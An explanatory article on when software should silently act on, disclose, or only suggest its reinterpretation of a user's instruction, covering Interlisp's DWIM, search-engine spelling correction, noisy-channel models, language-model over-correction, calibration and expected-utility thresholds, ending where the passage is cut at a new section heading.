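# Silent and suggested reinterpretation of user instructions

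## What it means to reinterpret an instruction, and how openly it can be done

A computer system reinterprets an instruction when it replaces or extends what the user said with what it infers the user meant. Search engines do this with misspelled queries, voice assistants with garbled requests, image generators with short prompts, and AI agents with tasks that leave details open. This often helps, because people mistype, half-remember names and leave out what seems obvious. But unlike a system that simply fails, one that reinterprets an instruction may do something the user never asked for, and the user may never find out.

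Two systems can make the same guess about a user's meaning and handle it very differently. Take a search for "aiprt", an example from Google's *Search with fewer keystrokes and better spelling* (2010). Most people who type it want "airport", and a search engine with a spelling corrector can work that out. It then has four ways to respond:

- Literal execution: the engine searches for "aiprt", lists whatever pages contain that string, and offers no alternative.
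- Suggested reinterpretation: the engine lists the pages for "aiprt" and adds a link reading "Did you mean: airport". It runs the new search only if the user clicks.
- Disclosed reinterpretation: the engine lists the pages for "airport" at once, states that it has done so, and gives a link back to "aiprt".
- Silent reinterpretation: the engine lists the pages for "airport" and shows no sign that the user typed anything else.

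Someone who did want an airport has to retype the query under literal execution and click once more under a suggestion, but does nothing extra under disclosed or silent reinterpretation. For someone looking for a small company that really is called Aiprt, changing the query is an over-correction, a change to an instruction that was right as given. If the change is disclosed, that person can undo it with one click on the link back, which is called an override. If it is silent, they see a page of airports with no link back and may conclude that the company has no website.

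A clarifying question is a suggestion made before any action. A search engine that asked first would show no results for "aiprt" until the user chose between that spelling and the suggested correction. Everyone has to answer, even people who typed exactly what they meant, so the method suits cases where acting on the wrong interpretation would do damage. A wrong page of search results does little harm, so search engines usually show some results with the choice beside them.

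### DWIM, an early automatic corrector

Programmers were arguing about these choices decades before web search. In 1970 Warren Teitelman, a computer scientist at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, added a feature called DWIM, for "do what I mean", to the company's version of Lisp, a programming language much used in artificial intelligence research. That version later became Interlisp. Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* traces the idea partly to a Fortran compiler's error message, "on line 70, DIMENSION is misspelled". He wondered why a compiler that could identify the intended word did not go on to compile the program. He was also prompted by a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he meant to type, even without knowing what the program was for.

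Lisp called DWIM only after an error, when it reached a name with no value or a function with no definition. DWIM looked for a close match among known names, substituted it and let the computation continue. It also repaired the stored program so the same mistake would not recur. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual demonstrates this with a short factorial function, typed with two misspelled names, an extra parenthesis, and a 0 and a 9 where the programmer had meant to hold down shift and type parentheses. Running the function on 3 set off five corrections and then printed the right answer, 6.

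Users could run DWIM in one of two modes. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections by itself and printed a message about each. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it printed the proposed correction with a question mark and waited. The choice mattered mainly for changes to stored programs, because DWIM always behaved as if in TRUSTING mode when the mistake was in a command typed for immediate execution. Some corrections to stored programs needed approval even in TRUSTING mode, including those for a 9 or 0 typed instead of a parenthesis and for "run-on" errors, where two words had been typed together. The parenthesis corrections probably needed approval because, as Teitelman pointed out, a missing parenthesis changed the structure of the whole expression as well as the spelling of one name.

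For most corrections, silence counted as approval. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM typed three dots followed by the default answer, normally yes, and carried on. It waited three times as long for corrections involving parentheses, and a user who wanted to think could press the space bar to stop the clock. Teitelman recalled people starting a computation, going for coffee and coming back to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way. So a CAUTIOUS correction was a suggestion if the user was at the keyboard, but a disclosed reinterpretation if they had left the room.

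DWIM also had a true clarifying question. When it moved a misplaced clause back to its proper position in a program, it sometimes needed a value that the computer had already calculated and discarded. It could recover the value only by running part of the program again, which is harmless for an addition but may not be for an operation that changes stored data. DWIM therefore printed "OK TO REEVALUATE", followed by the expression, unless it could establish that the expression was safe to repeat, for instance because every function in it was on a list of safe ones. The question was about the consequences of running the expression again, since DWIM had already settled what the programmer meant.

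The Interlisp-D Reference Manual says that in either mode DWIM "always informs you of its action". For a typed command, it printed an equals sign and the corrected word. For a stored program, it printed the old spelling, the name of the function and the new spelling, with an arrow to mark the change. The same chapter lists a few exceptions. DWIM expanded a quotation mark in front of a name, and the abbreviation F/L, into their full Lisp forms without a message or a request for approval. These were closer to shorthand than to mistakes, so DWIM hardly had to guess what the user meant.

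### When a correction destroys something

*Automatic Error Correction*, an earlier version of the Interlisp manual chapter, argues that automatic correction was safe. Even when DWIM was wrong, "no harm is done", because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could stop the computation, reverse the change with the UNDO command and make the right correction by hand. A footnote describes one possible exception, in which a mistaken correction set off "a destructive computation" and lost information before the user could interrupt, but says this had not yet happened.

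The best-known DWIM story describes such an incident. It comes from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang and folklore, and FOLDOC's *DWIM* entry reproduces it. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. The text editor there marked backup files with a "$" at the end of the name, so a programmer who wanted to free some disk space typed "delete *$". DWIM reported that it had found no files matching "*$" and was assuming the user meant "delete *", then began deleting every file on the disk. The programmer lost about half a dozen files before managing to halt the machine.

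The story is undated and doesn't name the victim, so it is weak evidence of how often DWIM did damage, but it is a very good example of how the safety argument can fail. The argument holds only if the original instruction failed and the correction can be reversed. "Delete *$" had not failed from the user's point of view, because there was nothing to delete and deleting nothing was the correct result. DWIM treated the empty result as a mistake. It announced its reinterpretation but started deleting without waiting for an answer, so the announcement gave the programmer only a chance to limit the loss.

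Even ordinary corrections could change something the user had typed on purpose. A beginner's primer for Interlisp warns that DWIM might interpret an unrecognized hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION as the subtraction "MY" minus "FUNCTION". Because DWIM also updated the stored function, the user then had to repair it.

Critics also complained more broadly that DWIM was suited to only one person's mistakes. *Evolution of Lisp* records that proponents of MacLisp, a rival version of Lisp, often remarked that DWIM seemed tuned to the typing errors Teitelman was prone to "and no others". They called it "Do What Teitelman Means" and claimed that MacLisp had a better feature, "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". The paper adds "rightly or wrongly" and does not settle the matter. The FOLDOC entry states more bluntly that Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typos and that it often mangled other people's.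 The earlier Interlisp manual, however, cites experience with "perhaps fifty" users and claims that DWIM almost never corrected anything wrongly, though it gives no counts.

The charge seems plausible, since the project began with one man's sticking keys, but nobody seems to have tested it, and both sides had an interest in the answer. DWIM's corrector also looked for errors common to touch typists in general, such as swapped letters, and it favoured function names that the user typed often. It also made some assumptions about equipment. The Model 33 teletype had the left parenthesis on the 8 key, and DWIM had to change when keyboards with it on the 9 key became common.

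### Correction notices in web search

Search engines faced the same problem with a far larger and less expert public. Early Google mostly made suggestions. According to O'Reilly's *Check Your Spelling*, a search for "hydrecefallus" returned pages with that spelling and asked whether the user meant "hydrocephalus". If no page contained the misspelling, Google ran the corrected search automatically. This resembles DWIM's rule of intervening only after a failure, and it shares the weakness of the "delete *$" case, because an empty page can be the right answer. Someone checking an odd name learns from an empty page that nobody has written about it.

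MSN Search, Microsoft's engine at the time, had by contrast corrected spelling automatically for some time before it tested a version with a notice in 2001. A search for "broccolli" returned results for "broccoli" along with the line "Spelling Corrected! Do not correct my spelling. Search for broccolli." But Search Engine Watch's *New MSN Search Emerges In Beta* reported that the link to the original search did not always appear. For example, the engine changed "geneology" to "genealogy" without offering a way to search for the original spelling. Yahoo was making automatic changes by October 2005, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo* (2005) reported that a misspelled search for "jewellery" produced both a notice and results for the corrected word.

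In 2007 the blog Google Operating System complained that Google was changing queries without telling users. A search for "oper labs" seemed to return results for "opera labs". Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines since 1996, discussed the complaint in Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected*. He did not object to automatic changes "as long as it's clearly shown somehow what you searched for", and cited Yahoo as the model. At the bottom of its results, Yahoo told users that it had searched for more than they typed and explained how to get an exact match.

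Sullivan doubted, however, that the "opera" case was a spelling correction. The search returned more pages than a search for "opera labs" alone, which suggested that Google was looking for both words and ranking the "opera" pages higher. The probable cause was stemming, which matches a word with its variants, such as "engine" with "engines". Sullivan could not be sure, and that is a fair argument for disclosure, because even a specialist comparing result counts had to guess what the engine had done to a two-word query.

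In the same year, Microsoft's engine, by then called Live Search, began searching for the corrected term directly, as Zafra reported in *Live Search Gets Smarter with AutoSpell Check and Stemming*. Google adopted a compromise first. From January 2009, when it suspected a misspelling, it showed two results for the corrected spelling by default, followed by the results for the original. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009) attributed the change to people ignoring the "Did you mean" link even though it was red. Cutts gave much the same explanation on Google's behalf in *Should we expect more spelling corrections in search results?*, saying that about one query in ten contained a misspelling and that some people never realized the link was there, however many others clicked it.

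In *What was new at Searchology?*, Cutts described three levels of intervention at Google in May 2009: the ordinary link, suggestions in the middle of the page, and two corrected results on top for cases "when we really think the user messed up". Putting corrected results first also made users less likely to land on pages that spammers had built around common typing errors.

Complaints about over-correction soon followed. A searcher quoted in The Googlization of Everything (2009) had typed "emotionml", the name of a technical standard (Emotion Markup Language), and got results for "emotion" at the top. A commenter on Cutts's post was looking for software called WeFiBar and got "WeBiNar". Cutts had recommended a plus sign or quotation marks for searching an exact word, but the commenter reported that neither helped. These are single anecdotes, and this design at least kept the original results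 further down the page.

By April 2010, Google was taking users straight to the corrected results when it was "highly confident" in a correction, and it had just extended this to 31 languages. According to Google Guide, Google dropped the plus sign operator in October 2011 and replaced it with quotation marks.

Yandex, the Russian search company, states its rule more exactly. If the probability of a typo is above a preset value, Yandex corrects the query automatically, shows a message saying so, and links to a search with the original wording. Yandex's *My query is corrected automatically* adds that a correction does not mean the company considers one spelling more correct than another. Google described a similar scale in March 2021, without mentioning a number. It asks "did you mean" when it is "pretty sure" what the user wants, and shows results for its own reading when it is "very confident".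 In the second case, it promises to always tell the user and offer a way back to the spelling as typed. It does this with a "showing results for" line and a "search instead" link, which Chouinard calls the escape hatch.

Bing, the successor to Live Search, also corrects queries automatically. It has received more than 2,000 different spellings of "Schwarzenegger", according to Kleban's *Bing Search Quality Insights*. In 2021, when Microsoft extended its correction models to more than 100 languages, it said that about 15% of queries were misspelled, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing* (2021). Bing also changes queries in ways unrelated to spelling, according to Microsoft's help page *Advanced search options*. It ignores very common words unless the user puts them in quotation marks or adds a plus sign, and it uses only the first ten terms of a query.

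Google's promise to notify users likewise covers spelling changes but leaves out many others. As of August 2026, Google tells users on its help page that results may match only some of their words, or may contain related words instead, so a search for "jogging shoes" can return pages that mention only "running". Adding terms in this way is a form of query expansion. To find out whether Google has done this, a user has to open a menu beside an individual result and read a panel called "About this result". If Sullivan was right about "oper labs", that change would now appear in the panel.

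## How a system guesses what the user meant

Before a system can offer or make a correction, it needs a guess at what the user meant and an estimate of how likely that guess is to be correct. DWIM could look for the intended name in a list of known names. A search engine has no such list, because people search for anything, including names that did not exist a week ago. The classic way to guess is the noisy-channel model, which Kernighan, Church and Gale applied to spelling in 1990.

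### The noisy-channel model

The model treats a misspelling as a message garbled in transit. The user has a word in mind but mistypes it or doesn't know how to spell it. The system receives only the typed string and has to infer the intended word from it.

The system first generates candidates. Lahmann (2024) explains in *Query Spelling Correction using Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that these are the dictionary words that can be reached from the typed string in the fewest edits, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. "Airport" is two edits from "aiprt", which lacks an "r" and an "o". In search, the typed string should also be a candidate, since the user may have meant it.

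The system then scores each candidate c against the typed string q:

P(meant c | typed q) ∝ P(typed q | meant c) × P(c)

The last term, P(c), is the prior, which is how often people mean c before the system considers what this user typed. Researchers call it the language model. The term before it is the error model, which gives the chance that someone who means c will type q. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is Bayes' theorem without its denominator, the overall probability of typing q, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect their ranking. To turn the scores into probabilities, the system divides each by their sum.

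Kernighan and colleagues built their error model from four tables of how often people dropped, added, swapped or replaced each letter in a list of known misspellings. They reported 87% accuracy on misspellings from 1988 news text. Peter Norvig's well-known spelling corrector, written on a flight in 2007 without internet access, has almost no error model. It leaves any dictionary word alone, and otherwise picks the most frequent dictionary word one edit away, or two edits away if there are none at one.

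An invented example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose one search in 10 million is for a certain surname, and people who mean the surname type it correctly 95% of the time. The surname is also a misspelling of an ordinary word. One search in 10,000 is for that word, and 1% of the people who mean the word type the surname instead.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of typing this string | Prior × chance | Probability |
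|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 1 in 10 million | 0.95 | 0.000000095 | 0.09 |
| Word | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.91 |

Very few people who want the word make this mistake, and the error model favours the surname by 95 to 1. But the prior favours the word by 1,000 to 1, so the word is still about ten times more likely.

Suppose the surname is 100 times more common among a group of users, perhaps because they live where the family comes from. Its prior rises to 1 in 100,000 and its score to 0.0000095, so the probability of the word falls to 0.10, even though the typing is the same. The surname becomes the more likely guess once it is about ten times more common than in the general population, so the best guess depends heavily on whose searches the system has counted.

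### Learning from query logs

Search engines can estimate both parts of the formula from their own records. *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge of web users* (Cucerzan and Brill, 2004) describes a Microsoft Research system that did this. Cucerzan and Brill estimated that roughly 10–15% of search queries contain errors, well above the rate in word processing.

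A dictionary was little help in finding those errors. Many valid queries contained words that no dictionary listed at the time, such as "shrek", "nsync" and "blog". Adding every new name would have let more errors through, because a typing error is more likely to match an entry in a larger dictionary. A dictionary also couldn't be used to tell whether a whole phrase was correct. "Limp biz kit" should have been the band "limp bizkit", but "sad tomatoes", which looks like a mistake, was a real band.

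Query logs contain better evidence, because most people spell most things correctly. In the log that Cucerzan and Brill examined, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstine" 149 times, along with rarer misspellings. The sign of a misspelling was a similar string that was much more common. A query's own frequency was not enough to identify one, since "britny spears" appeared far more often than the correctly spelled "bayesian nets".

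The system's language model used counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the query logs. Its error model gave each kind of edit a penalty, adjusted using log statistics. The system could also correct a query in several small steps, each producing a more probable string. It turned "anol scwartegger" into "arnold schwartnegger", then "arnold schwarznegger", and finally "arnold schwarzenegger". It could not change two neighbouring dictionary words at once, which stopped it from turning "log wood" into "dog food".

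Two annotators checked 1,044 queries picked at random from a day's log, and the system's output matched theirs on 81.8%. On the 180 misspelled queries, it produced the annotators' correction 67.2% of the time. This fell to 52.8% when the system had a dictionary but no query logs, and to 41.7% when it ignored word pairs, but only to 66.1% when it weighted every edit equally. The system therefore depended much more on data about what people search for than on a detailed model of their typing errors.

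Cucerzan and Brill's system also proposed changes to 131 of the 864 valid queries, or 15%. For example, it changed "zx6e" in "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6e" to "zx6r", a more popular motorcycle. Cucerzan and Brill tolerated such errors because they intended the changes as suggestions, and a needless suggestion does the user little harm. They expected a real search engine to have a separate component for deciding whether to show a suggestion.

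The annotators also had to guess what users meant. For "gogle" they chose "goggle" and the system chose "google", so the system's answer counted as an error. A second test came closer to what users wanted by using pairs of similar queries that the same person had typed in succession, such as "audio flie" and "audio file". Agreement with the annotators was 73.1%, but after reviewing the disagreements by hand, Cucerzan and Brill judged 85.5% of the system's answers correct or reasonable. Later systems used more evidence. In *A Large Scale Ranker-Based System for Search Query Spelling Correction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2010) made the noisy-channel model part of a more general program for ranking candidates.

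### Real-word errors and session context

Some mistakes produce another valid word, as when someone types "golf war" for "gulf war". These real-word errors are harder to catch because the typed word also has a fairly high prior probability, and only the surrounding words suggest a mistake.

In *Detecting and Correcting Real-Word Errors in E-Commerce Search*, Moore, Cao and Zhao (2020) studied typing errors that produce another real word, such as "hammer grill" for "hammer drill", in searches at Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. They listed suspicious word pairs and matched each with the most-searched similar pair. The suspicious pairs appeared in about 4% of searches. In a hand check of 1,000, about 70% were real mistakes, which suggests that about 2.8% of searches contained such an error. The other suspicious pairs, such as "dark tiles", were correct as typed.

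Adding the list to Home Depot's spelling corrector raised its accuracy on about 1,500 known real-word errors from 4.8% to 20.0%. But on a random sample of 2,200 queries, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.0%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the gain may make up for the loss. That seems unlikely, since a 15-point gain on 2.8% of searches adds only about 0.4 points overall, and the random sample should already reflect that gain.

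A user's earlier searches can supply the context that a two-word query lacks. *Context-Aware Query Rewriting for Improving Users' Search Experience on E-commerce Websites* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes a shopper who typed "dodger posters". The query makes sense as typed, since the Dodgers are a baseball team, but the shopper had just searched for "dodge banners" and "mopar poster", which both relate to cars. A model that could use those searches rewrote the query as "dodge poster", while one that could not produced "dodger flag".

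In the formula, the session replaces a prior for all users with a prior for this user at this moment. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who search for "bumblebee costumes" buy the film character and 30 buy the insect. With only this information, a shop can fill 70% of the page with film costumes and the rest with insect costumes, although hardly any shopper wants both kinds. If the shopper searched for "Transformers movie" earlier in the session, they very probably want the film character.

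Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, trained their model on about 3 million shopping sessions, each ending in a purchase. They had it produce ten rewrites per query and scored the best one. That rewrite put the product the shopper eventually bought among the first 16 results 20.1 points more often than the original query did. A comparable model without the session history gained 15.9 points. Scoring the best of ten is generous, since a system that rewrites silently usually has one attempt. In a five-day live test covering more than 30 million sessions, the system used a single rewrite alongside the original query. Revenue rose and shoppers rephrased their searches less often, but the paper gives no figures for either.

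The training data also has a weakness. The model learned to turn the second-to-last query of a session into the last one, on the assumption that the last query was what the shopper had wanted all along. One shopper searched for "iphone 11 pro case snow leopard" and then for the same case with "tiger". The change doesn't correct a typo, so the shopper had probably moved on to another idea. The model's ten suggestions for the "snow leopard" query included "disney" and "totoro" and had similar scores, but none mentioned a tiger.

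### Doing nothing as a baseline

Most queries contain no misspellings, so a program that never changed anything would have scored 82.8% on Cucerzan and Brill's first test, one point more than their system. A corrector that changes queries automatically is therefore worth having only if it fixes more queries than it spoils.

Hagen and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale with the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017*, a set of 54,772 real queries checked by hand. The annotators listed alternative spellings for 9,171 of them. *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction* (Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen, 2024) reports that only Google's corrector did better in the 2017 study than leaving the queries unchanged.

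Lahmann repeated the exercise in 2023 on 21,909 of the queries, adding two programs designed for ordinary text. These were Hunspell, the spell checker in Firefox and LibreOffice, and pyspellchecker, which follows Norvig's method.

| Corrector | Correct queries made wrong | Wrong queries fixed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Google, 2017 | 172 | 1,347 | 92.8% |
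| Google, 2023 | 225 | 1,381 | 92.7% |
| Bing, 2017 | 230 | 265 | 87.6% |
| Bing, 2023 | 457 | 1,852 | 93.8% |
| Hunspell | 4,498 | 391 | 68.7% |
| pyspellchecker | 9,114 | 292 | 47.2% |

Hunspell and pyspellchecker did badly because they treated names, abbreviations and slang as errors. The result is partly unfair to Hunspell, because Lahmann always took its first suggestion, whereas the program normally offers the writer a list to choose from.

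For Google, Lahmann counted only the corrections it applied by itself, not those it offered under "Did you mean". In 2023, Google spoiled about 1.2% of the correct queries and fixed about half of the wrong ones. Bing's query-correction mode fixed two-thirds and scored higher overall, but it spoiled twice as many correct queries as Google. The overall score treats one spoiled query as cancelling one repaired query, which may not be how users feel about it. The queries also date from 2006, so the search engines may have treated names that were popular then as mistakes in 2023.

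### Over-correction by language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on far more text than any dictionary maker has read and can use the whole query as context, so it might be expected to solve these problems. Zelch and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2024, by instructing it to correct all spelling errors in each of 297 queries from three standard search benchmarks.

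In the largest set, 200 queries with 63 errors, GPT-3.5 fixed 48 errors, compared with 14 for Hunspell and 17 for pyspellchecker, but it wrongly changed 42 queries. Across all three sets, it wrongly changed 62 queries, compared with 75 for Hunspell and 113 for pyspellchecker. A more cautious method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, wrongly changed one query but fixed only 9 of the 63 errors. On average, search results were best when the queries were left unchanged.

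These counts probably make GPT-3.5 look worse than it was. Many of its changes only added a question mark or tidied the grammar, and Zelch and colleagues concede that such changes might not be wrong. It was also the only corrector to fix misspelled personal names, such as "natalie holloway", which should be "natalee holloway". The older programs made stranger mistakes, such as changing "wifi" to "wife".

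Ye, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *QSpell 250K*, tested the stronger GPT-4 on the Webis queries. Only 39% of its corrections were right (its precision), and it fixed 44% of the errors (its recall). On a new collection of mostly Chinese queries, its precision was 74%. About half of the queries in that collection contained errors, compared with one in six in the Webis corpus. This probably explains part of the gap, because a larger share of a corrector's changes are needless when there are fewer errors to find.

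Newer models still over-correct when asked only to fix mistakes. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, gave English learners' sentences to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. The basic prompt included an instruction to return a sentence unchanged if it had no errors. The models still rewrote correct phrases, and precision was often below 45%. Some of those edits were harmless polishing that the models had not been asked to do.

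Telling the models to make minimal edits improved precision but lowered recall by 6 to 22 points. Karpo and Chernodub got better results by adding examples and a list of 25 error types, and by submitting several sentences together. On one test set, these changes raised Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision by 20.8 points, and a further refined prompt brought it to 82.3%. Unexpectedly, Gemini left more sentences unchanged when it received them in a group, 50.5% with 120 at once compared with 33.8% one at a time. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the model's attention is divided among too many sentences for stylistic rewriting, but they did not test this.

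Another remedy is to run the same model several times and see which changes recur. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, generated eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the edits that appeared in enough of them. On web text with few errors, requiring all eight to agree raised the precision of a small Llama model from 19.8% to 37.9%, but recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%, so the model missed many more real errors.

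Language models can avoid over-correction when the task has clear limits. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had language models modernize the spelling of English texts from 1500 to 1650. The models had to change "fallynge" to "falling" but keep old forms such as "hath". About three-quarters of the 7,489 words needed no change. Accuracy was generally above 97%.

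In another of their tests, models had to find the headwords of Old English words. Checking the answers against a dictionary corrected 2,715 mistakes and introduced 220. Old English gains no new names of products or celebrities, so a word missing from the dictionary is much more likely to be an error than it would be in a web search.

### Calibration

Whether a system should act on its guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right, so the system needs an accurate estimate of that probability. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure calibration in language models by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

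The results vary widely between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% on a question-answering test but was right about 82% of the time. Someone relying on its confidence figures would expect about one error in 50 answers but get about nine. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident on a harder version that buried the evidence.

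*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better. Two models scored better than the human tester on a measure that penalizes misplaced confidence, while several did worse than calibrated random guessing.

The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy is largest on difficult tasks. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered 16–29% of questions correctly on a hard multiple-choice exam stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and its success rate was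 10%. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates probably widened that gap.

Part of the trouble is how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a company using someone else's model usually lacks. Goto and colleagues used agreement between repeated answers, which doesn't require that access.

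All of these confidence studies used problems with checkable answers. A user's intention is harder to check, because often only the user knows it, so good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to guesses about what someone meant.

A system can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong about a particular group. In the surname example, a corrector that always chooses the word, with 91% confidence, is right 91% of the time across all users. Among people for whom the surname is 100 times more common, it is right about 10% of the time. This group is too small to affect the average much, so the system would pass an ordinary calibration test unless someone measured the group separately.

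## When to act on the guess and when to offer it

Even with a well-calibrated probability that a guess is right, the decision to act on it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A guess with a 90% chance of being right may be good enough for choosing search results, but not for choosing which files to delete. Decision theorists combine probability and harm by calculating expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

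### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this idea to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step, so the program needs a rule for when to step in. Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

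Each choice has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. Horvitz used symbols for these values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose first that LookOut cannot ask. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2, and doing nothing is worth p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1. These are equal at p = 0.62, so LookOut should act above that probability and do nothing below it. In general:

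action threshold = L / (L + B)

L is what the user loses from an unwanted action, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. B is what they gain from a wanted one, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The option to ask creates two thresholds instead of one. In this example, LookOut should do nothing below p = 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. Asking is useful in the middle range because an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment. If questions were so annoying that asking was worth less than 0.69, LookOut should never ask.

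The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the action threshold rises. It does less harm on a large screen, so the threshold falls. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

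Horvitz also recommended limiting the harm of wrong guesses by "doing less". When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Google's 2009 design similarly limited the harm by placing two results for the corrected query above the original results. Horvitz argued for the method but gave no figures on how often people welcomed LookOut's help, so the paper doesn't show how well it worked.

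### The costs of suggestion, disclosure and silence

What Horvitz calls acting covers both disclosed and silent reinterpretation. Comparing them with a suggestion takes four quantities:

- p is the chance that the guess is right.
- k is the cost to the user of taking up a suggestion, such as a click.
- n is the cost of reading a notice.
- R is the expected cost of a wrong substitution: (chance of noticing × cost of undoing) + (chance of not noticing × harm).

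R is lower with disclosure (R_d) than with silence (R_s), because a notice makes the mistake easier to see and undo. The expected cost of each option is then:

- Suggested reinterpretation: pk
- Disclosed reinterpretation: n + (1 − p)R_d
- Silent reinterpretation: (1 − p)R_s

When a system suggests its guess, the user clicks to accept it if it is right and can ignore it if it is wrong. If the system acts on the guess and shows a notice, every user has to glance at it. If it acts without a notice, the user loses nothing unless the guess is wrong.

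For illustration, let k be 1, n be 0.05 and the harm from an unnoticed mistake be 50, all in clicks. With a notice, users spot 80% of wrong substitutions and undo each one in 2 clicks, so R_d = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6. Without a notice, they spot only 10% and need 5 clicks to undo each one because they have no link back, so R_s = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.5.

| Chance the guess is right | Suggestion | Disclosed | Silent |
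|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 4.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Disclosed action has a lower expected loss than a suggestion when the chance of error, 1 − p, is below (k − n) / (k + R_d). That is 0.95 / 12.6, or 7.5%, so the action threshold is p = 0.925. Silent action has a lower expected loss than disclosed action when the chance of error is below n / (R_s − R_d), which is 0.05 / 33.9, or about 0.15%. The system would have to be right more than 99.85% of the time to justify silence, because silence saves the user only a glance at a notice and makes each mistake much worse.

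A designer who compares silence only with a suggestion would get a very different answer, because silence beats a suggestion above p = 0.978. At p = 0.98, the loss is 0.91 for silence and 0.98 for a suggestion, but it would be only 0.28 for a disclosed change.

### Greater harm and irreversible actions

The thresholds rise quickly as the harm from an unnoticed mistake grows. The other numbers stay the same in this table.

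| Harm | Disclosure beats suggestion above | Silence beats disclosure above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.925 | 0.9985 |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.99986 |
| 5,000 | 0.9991 | 0.999986 |

This is a reason not to use one confidence threshold for everything a system does. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes Horvitz's analysis and shows formally that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help may give the wrong answer when the possible actions differ in other ways, such as risk.

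The harm estimate can determine whether a spelling corrector should rewrite a query or only suggest a correction. *Query rewriting with spell correction suggestions* (Li, Ahmed et al., 2009), a Yahoo patent, describes a search engine that scores how likely it is that the user meant the original query and rewrites the query if the score is below a threshold. The patent gives an error rate of 20–30% for an older method that took the top-ranked correction. That method might change "walmark", the name of a real company, to "walmart". With a harm of 50, a corrector that is right 70–80% of the time should only make suggestions. With a harm of 5, the action threshold of 0.736 falls inside that range, so the choice depends on the corrector's exact accuracy.

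Irreversible actions raise the threshold further because a user who notices the mistake still can't undo it, so R_d equals the full harm. With a harm of 50, the action threshold rises from 0.925 to 0.981. With a harm of 5,000, acting and telling the user is justified only if the error rate is below about one in 1,000 when users can undo mistakes, or about one in 5,000 when they can't.

Taken literally, the formula also favours silence over disclosure for irreversible actions, because it counts the burden of a notice but no benefit when the action can't be undone. This is a fault in the formula, since a user who is notified may still be able to stop the action partway, as in the "delete *$" story, restore a backup, or warn others.

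### Estimating the costs

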